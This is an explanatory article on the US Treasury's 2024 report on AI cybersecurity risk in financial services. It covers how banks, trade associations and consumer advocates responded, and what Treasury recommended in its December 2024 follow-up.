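# Reception and follow-up of the US Treasury's 2024 report on AI cyber risk in finance

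## What the March 2024 report found and promised

The U.S. Department of the Treasury published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* on 27 March 2024. The report, about fifty pages long, describes how U.S. banks and other financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to catch intruders and fraudsters, and how criminals use it against them. It ends with ten next steps for Treasury, other agencies and the industry. Treasury requested public comments in June 2024 and issued a second report that December. In early 2026, a joint group of regulators and firms published a shared AI vocabulary and a set of risk tools.

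### Origin and method

President Joe Biden's government-wide order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, gave the Treasury secretary 150 days to publish a report on best practices for financial institutions on managing "AI-specific cybersecurity risks". Treasury published it a day before the deadline. According to the press release from the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024), the department's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection led the work, and the report imposed no requirements and neither endorsed nor discouraged the use of AI. Todd Conklin, then Treasury's chief AI officer and deputy assistant secretary for cyber, discussed the report at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton shortly before the firm summarised it in *Treasury’s Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024).

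Treasury relied on two standing bodies. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), founded in 2002, is an industry-led non-profit through which about 50 trade associations, market utilities and large firms work with the government on security. Its counterpart for regulators, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), coordinates financial regulators and promotes partnerships with private firms. Several FSSCC committees helped Treasury with its research, and the council contributed a paper that Treasury attached as an annex.

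The report's evidence came from 42 interviews in late 2023. Treasury listed 42 outside participants, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Microsoft, Google Cloud, NVIDIA, several security companies and the main banking trade associations. Only five were small lenders: Chesapeake Bank, Lewis & Clark Bank, Optus Bank, Passumpsic Bank and Northwest Preferred Federal Credit Union. None were consumer advocacy groups.

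Treasury wrote that its observations reflected participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how firms actually used AI. The report left out consumer and investor protection, financial stability and "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Treasury took no position on whether the existing rules had gaps. It did report that every participant thought current regulation allowed "prudent innovation", but most participants were regulated firms, their suppliers or their associations.

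### What the interviews turned up

Much of the AI that participants described was not new. Financial firms had used machine learning, software that learns patterns from past data, to detect fraud for more than a decade. Its use in cybersecurity was more recent. Older security tools scan for known signatures of malicious code, whereas newer ones learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. They can therefore catch an intruder who uses a firm's own administration software and leaves no signature.

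Firms were more hesitant about generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images, audio or code. They told Treasury that it was costly and very difficult to validate for uses that demand high confidence in the output. Many prioritised low-risk uses such as helping programmers write code, and most used systems inside their own part of a cloud service rather than public versions. Some doubted that their existing risk frameworks could cover generative AI. Regulators said firms should manage AI as they would any other technology, and pointed to existing guidance, including that on model risk management, the checks they expect on how a bank develops, validates and uses a quantitative model.

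Treasury described a widening "capability gap" between the largest and smallest institutions in building AI systems. One firm had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, and AI suppliers said that larger firms had approached them with thousands of possible uses. Smaller firms said they lacked the IT resources and expertise to develop models. They relied entirely on outside suppliers, including the core providers that run a bank's basic systems for deposits, loans and payments. Some had trouble getting their own data from those providers. Treasury thought that a small firm could catch up by moving to cloud services, though firms already using them would have had longer to experiment. It is easy to believe that large firms were pulling ahead, but one headcount and the testimony of a handful of small lenders cannot show how wide the gap was or how fast it was growing.

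A related problem is the "fraud data divide". Fraud models improve with the number and variety of past frauds in their training data, and large banks have more customers and therefore more fraud on file. One large firm told Treasury it estimated that models trained entirely on its own records had cut fraud by 50%, but Treasury gave no baseline, period or dollar amount. Treasury reasoned that if big banks block more fraud, fraudsters are likely to move to institutions with weaker defences. Several interviewees thought this might lead to consolidation, with more business going to large institutions.

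Sharing records would be the obvious remedy, and there was a precedent in the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which firms had exchanged information about cyber threats since 1999. Nothing comparable existed for fraud, although the American Bankers Association (ABA) was developing a pilot exchange. Treasury also cautioned that transaction histories are sensitive, and that a model trained on past fraud cases could inherit bias if those cases over-represent some demographic groups.

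Treasury also expected AI to deepen firms' dependence on suppliers. Institutions of every size bought at least some of their security or fraud AI from outside, and many found that their supplier had bought it from somebody else. A long supply chain matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Someone who corrupts that data anywhere along the chain ("data poisoning") can change what the finished system does, and the bank using it may have no way to detect the change. Treasury advised financial firms, which remain responsible for the result, to ask suppliers where they used AI, whose models their products were built on and whether they would give notice of changes.

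### Two judgments about the threat

Treasury expected criminals to use generative AI to make phishing messages more convincing, write and vary malicious code, and find weaknesses in a firm's systems. Participants consistently named impersonation as a chief concern. In a 2024 case that Treasury cited, fraudsters reportedly posed as a company's chief financial officer and tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million.

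Treasury therefore concluded that attackers using the new tools would probably have the advantage, "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. If AI helps attackers find and exploit a flaw faster, they can break in before the defender has installed the fix. Treasury also reported that "many industry experts" believed firms could manage most AI-related cyber risks like those of other IT systems. The two views are compatible, since a familiar kind of attack can still happen faster than a firm can respond.

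By late 2026 the forecast that attackers would initially have the advantage looks right, though the advantage has lasted longer than "initially" might suggest. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and one of its chief technology officers expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of a Trump administration executive order, according to Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting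 U.S. government*.) The opinion that firms can manage the risk like other IT risk has held up in part. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the FBI now advises firms to automate containment, because the attacks move much faster than human ones. It also advises them to bar any internal AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices from initiating payments without human validation, a rule few IT departments would have had in 2024. For finance in particular, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors global financial risks for the G20 governments, called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey's letter warned of risk and did not document attacks on banks,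 but he asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology, which no bank can handle alone through its ordinary IT controls.

### The ten next steps

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for all industries, and many financial firms had drawn on it for their own policies. A "nutrition label" would be a standard description of a supplier's AI system, stating what data the model was trained on, where that data came from and what happens to data that customers submit. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a system's output, which participants found especially hard with generative AI. Digital identity covers electronic credentials, such as mobile driver's licences, that could replace paper documents and weak passwords.

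The wording of Treasury's commitments ranged from "will convene" to "will explore". The table separates what Treasury promised to do from what it only offered to look into.

| Next step | What Treasury undertook | What it offered to explore or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common AI lexicon | Develop a shared vocabulary with FBIIC agencies and FSSCC members (it "intends to") | – |
| 2. Capability gap | Nothing firm | Seek to start talks among FSSCC members, core providers, their overseers and consumer advocates; explore ways to widen small firms' access to AI |
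| 3. Fraud data divide | Work with the sector, including the ABA and FS-ISAC, to improve sharing of Treasury's fraud data; convene an internal anti-fraud "surge team" | Possible use of government fraud records in a shared pool for training AI |
| 4. Regulation | Map current and expected rules on AI in cybersecurity and fraud with the FBIIC and FSSCC | Closer coordination among regulators, perhaps through AI-specific groups |
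| 5. NIST framework | Help NIST's AI Safety Institute set up a financial working group, with a sector version of the framework as the goal | – |
| 6. Data supply chains and "nutrition labels" | Work with the sector, NIST and two other federal agencies to decide whether the idea deserves more study | The labels and the best practices themselves |
| 7. Explainability | Study the problem for cybersecurity and fraud with the sector, NIST and research programmes | – |
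| 8. Human capital | Nothing; advice to firms on training staff | – |
| 9. Digital identity | Continue to monitor new systems | Support for federal and state standards "as appropriate" |
| 10. International coordination | Continue talks with the UK and the EU, and work through the FSB, the OECD and the G7 | New G7 projects if the group finds gaps in cybersecurity |

Four of these rows list actions that would produce something an outsider could later check: a lexicon, a map of the rules, a working group on the NIST framework and a surge team. Treasury set no deadline for any of them. The phrase "will work with" can mislead because it covers different levels of commitment. Treasury commits only to discussing whether to go further on nutrition labels, but on fraud data it states an aim, which is to improve how it shares its own records.

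Treasury made its weakest commitments on some of the most serious problems found in the interviews. It warned that the shortage of skilled staff could leave most institutions "entirely reliant on third parties" for AI, but promised nothing on human capital. Its press release listed the capability gap first among the ten steps and the lexicon eighth. Yet Treasury had named a product and the partners who would help write it only for the lexicon, while offering to seek conversations and explore opportunities on the capability gap.

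## How the banking industry responded

Banking associations welcomed the March 2024 report, which some had helped Treasury produce. Their fullest statements came in August 2024, when they answered Treasury's request for public comments on AI in finance more broadly. In those letters, the banks argued that existing rules already covered their use of AI. They complained mostly about state legislatures and the companies that sell them AI.

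### First reactions

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small local banks, published *Treasury spotlights AI risks for financial sector* (2024) the day after the report. Treasury had described these banks as falling behind, so ICBA's opinion would have been useful, but the notice lists the report's subjects without assessing them. ICBA also reminded readers that it had asked the White House budget office to have federal banking agencies base their use of AI on agreed public-private standards.

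John Carlson (2024), ABA's senior vice president for cybersecurity regulation and resilience, gave the association's members a longer account on 11 April in *Treasury: AI-fueled cyber threats bring new challenges*. He mostly summarised Treasury's findings, including bankers' worries about future rules and about countries regulating AI in different ways. His one proposal was that Treasury model some of the next steps on AI on the joint effort on cloud computing that it had started with the industry in 2023, which had a steering group chaired by financial-sector leaders.

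A week later, Treasury and the industry announced a similar effort at ABA's headquarters in Washington, with monthly meetings on subjects such as how the sector could use AI and how to close the capability gap. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking sector, regulators announce joint effort to address AI risks* (2024), ABA president Rob Nichols expected AI to make fraud and cybercrime worse, but said that banks had used the technology for longer than most industries. Deborah Guild, chair of the FSSCC and head of enterprise technology and security at the bank PNC, warned that the AI banks adopt for defence might introduce its own vulnerabilities. Treasury's Todd Conklin said that government and industry had previously identified problems together without materially addressing them "in a regulatory manner", but that this had changed. The Journal reported no new rule, deadline or product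 beyond the meetings. By August, according to ABA, the FSSCC and the FBIIC were developing projects on identity, authentication and fraud, including best practices against deepfakes.

Law firms examined what the report might require of their clients. In *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud*, Mintz stressed Treasury's view that existing laws and guidance apply to AI even where they don't mention it. Mintz also found it interesting that Treasury had not demanded full explainability everywhere, but had suggested best practices for using generative AI without it, such as keeping training data clean and choosing uses that need no explanation. Mintz contrasted this with a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest arising from their predictive software.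 Mintz thought this requirement could sharply restrict "black box" tools.

Mintz concluded that Treasury wanted firms to know the risks and manage them, and it forecast no new Treasury rules. Debevoise was more inclined to expect new rules and told financial firms to "prepare for further regulatory development" by adopting the practices in the report. It did not say which agency would act or on what subject. A law firm risks little by giving this advice, since clients seldom complain if the rules never come.

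None of these writers disputed a finding or faulted Treasury's method. But they are a small sample, drawn from trade bodies and law firms, and others may have published substantive criticism that spring.

### Contributors among the audience

The American Bankers Association (ABA) had been involved in preparing the report, so it was not a disinterested reader. Carlson disclosed that Treasury had interviewed ABA staff for the report. In autumn 2023, ABA had also organised a series of meetings between financial experts, Treasury and other officials. The meetings supported the FSSCC's research and development committee, which wrote the six-page paper that Treasury annexed to the report. ABA co-chairs that committee, according to its *Response to Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks* (2024).

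One sentence shows how closely the two organisations worked. ABA Banking Journal's *White paper* (2024) quoted the annexed paper's request to government, which begins "Regulators should identify clear regulatory outcomes and objectives" and then asks that firms have room to choose effective ways of managing risk. ABA repeated the sentence word for word in its August lobbying letter to Treasury, five months after Treasury had published the industry recommendation in an annex to its report.

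Other contributors also had reason to be pleased. IBM (2024) urged customers to download the report and told them that its cloud team had worked with Treasury to have the concerns of its financial clients' council included. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large and regional U.S. banks and major foreign ones, also had a senior role in the FSSCC. In *BPI Statement Before House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection*, Heather Hogsett (2024) mentioned co-chairing the FSSCC's policy committee. That testimony, given five weeks after the report, covered cyber incident reporting and did not discuss Treasury's findings on AI. BPI put its view on record in its August letter.

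None of this is improper, since Treasury could hardly have studied how banks use AI without asking them, and ABA disclosed its part. But approval from people who supplied the material is weak evidence that it was accurate or complete. Treasury had also given them little to object to, as it imposed no requirements and publicly credited ABA and BPI with trying to close the gap in fraud information. The early reactions include no endorsement from anyone who had no hand in the report, or who had checked one of its claims, such as the 50% fall in fraud at one large firm, against data. Either would have been stronger evidence.

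### The request for information

The U.S. Treasury published its *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register on 12 June 2024, with comments due by 12 August. A request for information (RFI) is a formal call for public comments that does not commit the agency to any action. This RFI was much broader in scope than the March report. It covered any company that provides or facilitates financial services, including banks, insurers and money transmitters, and Treasury asked about effects on consumers and investors as well as firms.

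Treasury asked 19 questions in three parts. The first four were about how firms use AI, what counts as AI, and whether small institutions face barriers. The next thirteen covered benefits and risks, including much of what Treasury had left out of its March report, such as discrimination in lending, privacy, predatory targeting and "dark patterns" (screen designs that manipulate people's choices). Treasury also asked how firms test their models, where their data comes from and how they manage outside suppliers. The last two questions were about what Treasury and others should do, and whether differences between countries' rules cause problems. Treasury asked for data and specific examples wherever possible.

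In the report's introduction, Treasury wrote that the regulators' principles for model risk management apply to any technology but might not suit certain AI models and tools, a doubt the banks would have to answer. It also noted that some firms had raised similar doubts in the 2023 interviews.

Conklin promoted the RFI at an ABA conference in Seattle, where he asked banks of all sizes to respond, "especially our smallest institutions". He said the answers would inform future policy and guidance. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024) reports that he also said bankers who preferred not to write could take part in the ABA effort instead. This was practical advice for a small bank with no policy staff, but Treasury would then hear about the bank's experience through an association it had already heard from at length. U.S. Treasury's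 *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* later reported that Treasury had received 103 letters.

### The case for existing rules

The American Bankers Association (ABA) and 21 state bankers associations replied on the last day for responses. They noted that examiners already inspect how banks manage risk. Banks use "three lines of defence": the business unit that uses a tool answers for its risks, a separate control staff sets limits and can stop its use, and internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. The ABA wanted banks to manage AI through this process and saw no need for a separate one. It described banks as cautious and said they were not yet using generative AI at scale. It also argued that blocking AI altogether was unrealistic because employees would use it anyway, unmonitored.

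The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI* (2024) set out the principle behind this position, that rules should depend on the activity and its risk, whatever technology a bank uses. Fair lending law, for example, applies to a loan decision whether a clerk, a simple formula or a neural network makes it. BPI argued that a single rule for all AI would treat very different activities alike and rely on a definition that would soon be out of date. It said an AI model should face stricter requirements than a traditional one only if its particular use creates more risk.

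This is a good argument against regulating a model just because it is called AI. It helps less in deciding when AI does add risk, which is the harder problem. That requires comparing the AI model with the older method, and a bank can't do this without knowing how the model was built and how it behaves. Banks often buy the model from a supplier, and ABA itself says suppliers often refuse to share that information.

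ABA first asked Congress to ensure that any AI law it passed for all industries would override state requirements and exempt banks from duties that duplicate their existing ones. It cited data privacy, where Congress had not overridden state laws. In ABA's view, this had left consumers with uneven protection and banks with heavy compliance costs. States had already begun to act on AI. In May 2024, Colorado enacted a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

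A single rule has obvious appeal for a bank that lends in many states. The override would remove state duties and the exemption would limit federal ones, so together they would leave banks with roughly the rules they have now. Whether consumers would lose by this depends on how well those rules work for AI, which Treasury was trying to find out. ABA argued that the gap in regulation was outside banking. It called banks the only industry that regulators examine on model risk, and wanted Congress to extend the banks' framework to technology companies and nonbank financial firms. This would add regulation of AI, mostly for the competitors and suppliers of ABA's members.

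The second request was for updated guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued the current guidance in 2011. It defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits that definition easily, but a system that drafts letters to customers does not. Under the guidance, methods outside the definition still need "a rigorous control process", but a bank must work out what that means for a language model. ABA asked which low-risk uses need no validation, how a bank should judge the "conceptual soundness" of a generative model (whether its design suits its purpose), and what performance tests the different kinds of language model require. These questions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with ABA's assurance that banks' existing frameworks were already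 mitigating the risks of AI.

ABA insisted that regulators take public comments before changing the guidance, with a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in mind. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons. In the circular, the CFPB said that "purchasing history" was too vague a reason, and that the lender might have to name the type of goods or the business concerned. Yet the CFPB's official commentary on the same regulation accepts "age of collateral" as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. ABA thought the two might be inconsistent and called on the CFPB to withdraw the circular. The conflict is arguable, since the circular concerns how specific a reason must be and the commentary concerns whether its relevance must be obvious. Still, a lender choosing an AI model needs to know what it must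 tell rejected applicants.

### Secretive suppliers and inconsistent examiners

ABA's most concrete evidence was that suppliers rarely help banks validate their products and often reject contract terms requiring transparency, saying the details are proprietary. Community banks lack the bargaining power to insist. Large banks can sometimes get a product customised, but they too struggle with the few companies that develop the most capable generative models. ABA warned that if many banks depend on those companies, one outage or cyberattack could hit them all, and similar outputs could lead them to make the same mistakes.

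Long contracts make this problem worse, because a supplier may add AI to ordinary software partway through a multi-year agreement. If the contract doesn't require notice, the bank may learn of the change only when it finds that it needs bias tests or model checks it had not budgeted for. It may also be unable to switch the feature off. The supplier itself may not know that one of its subcontractors has started using AI. ABA admitted that many community banks had not yet assessed whether their suppliers used AI.

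ABA proposed a standard-setting body that would certify suppliers' products, so that thousands of banks would not each have to investigate the same company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had asked for views on such a scheme in 2020 but dropped it after a change of leadership. ABA also wanted standard disclosure forms, an idea close to Treasury's "nutrition labels". In November 2026, the FDIC endorsed a new private non-profit that will develop voluntary standards and assessments for products and services sold to banks, ABA Banking Journal reported. This is much like ABA's proposal, but voluntary standards will not by themselves make a reluctant supplier disclose information.

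The American Bankers Association departed from strict technology neutrality when it wanted suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI, since that duty applies to a specific technology. This is defensible because a bank cannot apply a neutral rule to a risk it does not know about. But it implies that AI creates some problems of its own that rules about lending or payments will not solve.

ABA's complaint about examiners was less well documented. It wrote that some had expected community bankers to explain the software code behind AI models, when they should have looked at the models' inputs, outputs and outcomes. It also said that some examiners wanted a detailed account of suppliers' AI, while others only asked how the bank was approaching the subject. If demands to explain code were common, they were a poor use of time, because a small bank that buys a product seldom has access to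 its code, and the code of a machine-learning model explains little of its behaviour. ABA did not say how many banks had faced such demands, from which agency or when, perhaps partly because Treasury had told commenters to leave out confidential supervisory information.

### Where other associations differed

The other industry letters make many of the same points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of associations suggests, because not all of the letters were written independently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shares whole sentences with ABA's letter, including one on how firms are developing practices so that "validation processes keep pace with technology". Either one group borrowed from the other or both used a common draft.

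The Chamber, which lobbies for businesses of all kinds, was more opposed to new measures than ABA. It saw "no evidence of gaps" in current regulation and thought that even formal guidance on AI would probably discourage firms from using AI. It argued that Treasury should hold public roundtables before recommending anything and should defer to each firm's main regulator. It also opposed strict explainability requirements on security grounds, arguing that forcing firms to reveal details of their training data and algorithms would make it easier for attackers to copy the models. The Chamber objected to a patchwork of state AI laws but defended state regulation of insurance, arguing that state insurance commissioners had kept their rules consistent.

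In *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), the Institute of International Finance (IIF) opposed AI-specific regulation "at this stage" and wanted supervisors to do research first. The IIF has about 400 member firms from more than 60 countries. Members had told it that broad new laws, such as the European Union's, sometimes covered applications that firms had used safely for years.

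In mid-2023, the IIF and the accounting firm EY surveyed 65 institutions. While 41% of respondents were extending their existing risk frameworks to AI, 39% had built or were building new ones to complement them. The industry was thus more divided in practice over whether existing frameworks are enough than it was in its letters. Some 84% already used AI or machine learning in live operations, but 77% restricted or banned generative AI. The respondents were members of an international association and included some of the world's largest banks, so the figures are weak evidence about community banks.

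The Institute of International Finance suggested that pre-trained language models could lower the barrier to entry for small firms, because these firms would not need large amounts of their own data. This seems plausible for tasks such as searching documents or writing code, but the models would help much less with the fraud data divide, which comes from a shortage of fraud records.

The American Fintech Council, a group of lenders, payment companies and banks, wrote in its *Federal* (2024) letter that it was "heartened" by the March report. Like ABA, the council wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but it was less satisfied with the federal rules, which it found unclear. It complained that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's lack the force of law, which leaves responsible firms uncertain. The council thought existing rules would generally suffice where AI helps an existing product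 reach more people, but that a wholly new product should have its own framework.

On lending, the council sided with Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America, which had asked regulators to make clear that lenders should search for "less discriminatory algorithms". In such a search, a lender compares versions of its credit model to find one that serves its business purpose equally well but disadvantages protected groups less. ABA, by contrast, had asked for flexibility in how banks meet their fair lending duties. It had warned that testing for disparate impact could be long, complicated and expensive, especially for small banks whose suppliers will not share the details of their models.

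## What consumer advocates asked for and what Treasury concluded

Consumer advocates answered the same request for information as the banks, and they agreed that existing law already covers AI. The banks concluded that few new rules were needed, while the CFPB wanted the law strictly enforced and the advocacy groups wanted new safeguards as well. Treasury's December 2024 report included some of what each side wanted but left most of the hard choices for later.

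### No exception for new technology

The CFPB told Treasury that firms sometimes behave as if consumer law made exceptions for new technology, which it does not. It said that a firm that cannot use a tool lawfully should not use it. The agency also argued that strict enforcement helps innovation, because firms that can get away with breaking the rules will spend money on evasion instead of better products.

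One of its main concerns was fraud screening, which the March report had treated mainly as a defence for banks. Suppliers give each consumer a fraud risk score, often using machine learning, and an honest person with a bad score can be refused a loan or an account. The CFPB said that companies compiling this information typically fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people dispute incorrect data. It gave no estimate of how many honest customers the tools turn away, which matters because a model can always stop more fraud by refusing more people.

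The CFPB also worried about chatbots that give wrong answers or fail to resolve disputes. It expected lenders to test their lending models regularly for intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and wanted them to search for and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. When its examiners saw disparities, they were already checking whether the lender had searched for such alternatives.

The agency opposed "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes the rules for a firm trying something new. It had run such programmes itself, and said that they had sometimes waived protections against discrimination and that firms had advertised its approvals as official endorsements. This is useful first-hand evidence, though the agency's leaders were judging their predecessors' work.

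### Testing, explanations and appeals

Americans for Financial Reform (2024) and 24 other groups wanted regulators to take a "rights-based" approach. They argued that managing risk only makes harm less likely, which is not enough when the harm is a civil rights violation. They asked regulators to classify any AI system that can make decisions about credit, housing or financial products as high-risk. Each system would need independent testing before release and regular audits afterwards. A firm whose system violated people's rights would face steep penalties and have to withdraw it.

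A risk-based regulator would also sort systems by risk and test them, so the practical difference is smaller than the coalition implied. The difference is whether a system's benefits can ever excuse a violation, and the coalition thought they could not. The coalition did not say who would do the testing or what result would count as a pass.

The coalition's most specific examples came from debt collection. The credit bureau Experian sells a service with nearly 100 "triggers", which alert collectors when, for example, a person finds a new job or pays off another debt. The groups feared that collectors would pursue people just as their finances were recovering. They also objected to unlimited automated voice calls and to advertisements that offer different terms to different protected groups.

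The Consumer Federation of America (2024) compared AI to medicines, which regulators review before anyone can sell them. AI would need more frequent testing, because a lender may retrain its model every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. That difference makes the comparison imperfect, but a better objection to such reviews is their cost, which would weigh most on small banks. The federation thought clear rules would help these banks, since many avoid AI because they do not know what regulators will accept. It also suggested that regulators create data sets on which lenders could train their models.

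Testing a lending model for discrimination requires data on applicants' race and sex, which most lenders do not have. Outside mortgages and small-business loans, federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking for it. Testers therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses. The federation cited a 2014 CFPB study that checked this method against mortgage records and found that it overestimated the share of minority applicants. It wanted the CFPB to explain how lenders could collect the data for testing, and to stop them from using it for marketing.

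Both the federation and Consumer Reports (2024) wanted guidance on how lenders should search for less discriminatory models. Consumer Reports argued that the search need not reduce accuracy much, because many different models usually predict about equally well and some of them will have less unequal effects. The federation described a harder case, in which a law firm's fairness monitoring of a model built by the lending company Upstart ended in a dispute over whether to accept a fairer but less accurate version. Upstart said that any loss of accuracy would hurt its competitive position. The dispute suggests that an equally accurate alternative is not always available, so useful guidance would have to specify how much accuracy a lender must give up.

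Consumer Reports also wanted people to have the right to know when AI helps make an important decision about them, to get specific reasons if the decision goes against them, and to appeal to a human. Lenders often explain a complex model with a second calculation that estimates which inputs mattered most. These estimates can miss how inputs interact, so a rejected applicant may get the wrong reason. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, which may predict less well. Consumer Reports thought estimates might be enough for marketing or fraud monitoring, but saw a strong case for readable models where a lender owes someone an explanation.

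It had some evidence on customer service from its February 2024 survey of 2,035 U.S. adults, in which 58% of people who had used a chatbot said they did not get the help they wanted, compared with 21% of those who dealt with a person. The two groups may have had different problems, and the figures do not separate generative AI from older chatbots.

The Consumer Federation of America went further on fraud data than Treasury had in March. It cited a survey of 158 financial institutions in which more than three in five called shared fraud data critical or very important, but only 16% took part in a sharing scheme. Brazil's central bank requires any firm using its instant payment system, Pix, to report fraud to a shared directory and use the information there. The federation wanted U.S. regulators to make sure that institutions share data too. It also wanted a person to review every decision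 to refuse an account, because automated identity checks already reject honest people who lack the right documents.

The groups did not want regulators to wait for new legislation, which would take years. The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, listed 11 existing statutory powers that financial regulators could apply to AI immediately.

### The December 2024 report

In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury published its summary of the responses. The 103 comment letters described AI use in almost every part of financial firms, from compliance to marketing. Generative AI was at an earlier stage. Treasury cited an IBM survey of 600 bank executives in which 78% said their institutions were implementing it for at least one purpose, but only 8% were doing so across the whole enterprise, according to a footnote. This fits the banks' description of themselves as cautious.

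Treasury left cybersecurity and financial stability out of its December report because it had covered them elsewhere, including in the March report. The December report did cover criminals' use of deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages in its discussion of illicit finance. But it did not re-examine the March report's cybersecurity findings, so it cannot be used to check them.

It made five recommendations:

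1. Governments, regulators and the industry should continue to work together on standards for AI in finance.
2. They should study gaps in the existing rules and the risk of harm to consumers, and look for solutions.
3. Financial regulators should keep coordinating on improvements to risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect of firms.
4. The industry and government should share more information about AI.
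5. Firms should check that each use of AI complies with the law before deployment, and check again periodically.

Treasury also listed six actions that "many respondents" supported. The table compares them with what it recommended.

| Action with support from many respondents | Treasury's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Align definitions of AI | No separate recommendation |
| Consider clarifying standards for data privacy, security and quality | Analyse the gaps further, then consider clarifying or adding to the standards |
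| Consider expanding consumer protections | Explore whether existing laws let people understand, control and correct the data that firms use |
| Consider clarifying how firms can comply with consumer law | Regulators "could clarify" how to assess models for discriminatory effects; firms should review their own uses |
| Improve regulatory frameworks and set consistent federal standards | Regulators should keep coordinating; agencies and firms should examine differences between banks and nonbanks |
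| Collaborate at home and abroad, share information and monitor reliance on a few suppliers | Continue international work, share more information, help small firms build AI capabilities and consider monitoring AI providers |

Treasury wrote that "many", "several" or "some" respondents held a view, and gave numbers only when one or two had made a point. "Many" could mean 20 or 70. The total number of respondents is also unclear, because Treasury included people who had given feedback directly to its staff. A simple tally would have had problems too, because ABA and 21 state associations sent one joint letter, and the 25 consumer, worker and civil rights groups sent another. Still, readers cannot tell from the report whether most respondents supported the six actions, or how much of the support for consumer protections came from outside the consumer groups.

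Treasury's fifth recommendation was a compromise. Advocates wanted independent testing before release, and some respondents suggested that regulators approve customer-facing AI in advance. Treasury agreed that AI should be checked before release but left the checking to the firms. It also encouraged regulators to clarify their expectations and suggested that they explain how the NIST framework fits in, but it did not answer the banks' specific questions about the model risk guidance.

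### Suppliers and nonbanks

The two sides came closest to agreeing on nonbank companies. ABA wanted nonbank lenders and technology firms to meet the same standards as banks, and Consumer Reports wanted active supervision of both banks and nonbanks. Treasury recommended only that agencies and firms evaluate how differences in supervision affect the use of AI and consider ways to make standards consistent.

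The Consumer Federation of America wanted bank regulators and the CFPB to supervise any outside company involved in a consumer-facing product. It opposed a special federal charter that could give such companies direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment services. The federation had in mind the recent collapse of a middleware company that connected consumer apps to banks. Tens of thousands of depositors risked losing money, and deposit insurance did not cover them because the partner banks had not failed. The collapse did not involve AI, but the company, like many AI suppliers, was outside regulators' supervision.

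Treasury's clearest request to Congress was to give the relevant agencies adequate powers to examine suppliers and enforce rules against them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal and state regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, had already asked for the same thing, noting in its 2024 annual report that some financial regulators have more power over suppliers than others. Bank regulators can already examine certain suppliers under the Bank Service Company Act, and some respondents wanted them to explore using that power for AI.

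FSOC's proposal covers suppliers "that interact with" regulated firms. This would clearly include a company that sells a fraud model to a bank, but it is less clear that it would include the developer of the underlying language model, which may never deal with the bank.

In March, Treasury had promised only to help decide whether the idea of "nutrition labels" deserved more study. In December, it also recommended working with the industry and regulators to develop such disclosures, which several respondents had supported. It did not adopt ABA's proposal to certify suppliers' products. One respondent had warned that a licensing requirement could leave the market with even fewer AI providers.

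### Fair lending since 2024

Treasury concluded that existing laws apply to AI but "may require enhancement". It wanted agencies to explore whether the main laws on credit reporting, lending discrimination and financial privacy are sufficient. Several respondents had asked for the privacy law to require a customer's consent before a bank shares their data with outside companies. The law often lets banks share this data unless the customer opts out. Other respondents feared that stricter rules would make it harder to train models, and Treasury did not side with either group.

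On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the March 2024 report. The revocation did not change lending law. But the CFPB, which had promised to enforce the law on AI, almost closed in 2025 because of a policy of not replenishing its funds, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. The administration later suspended the policy, and in September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the agency's head could not refuse the money.

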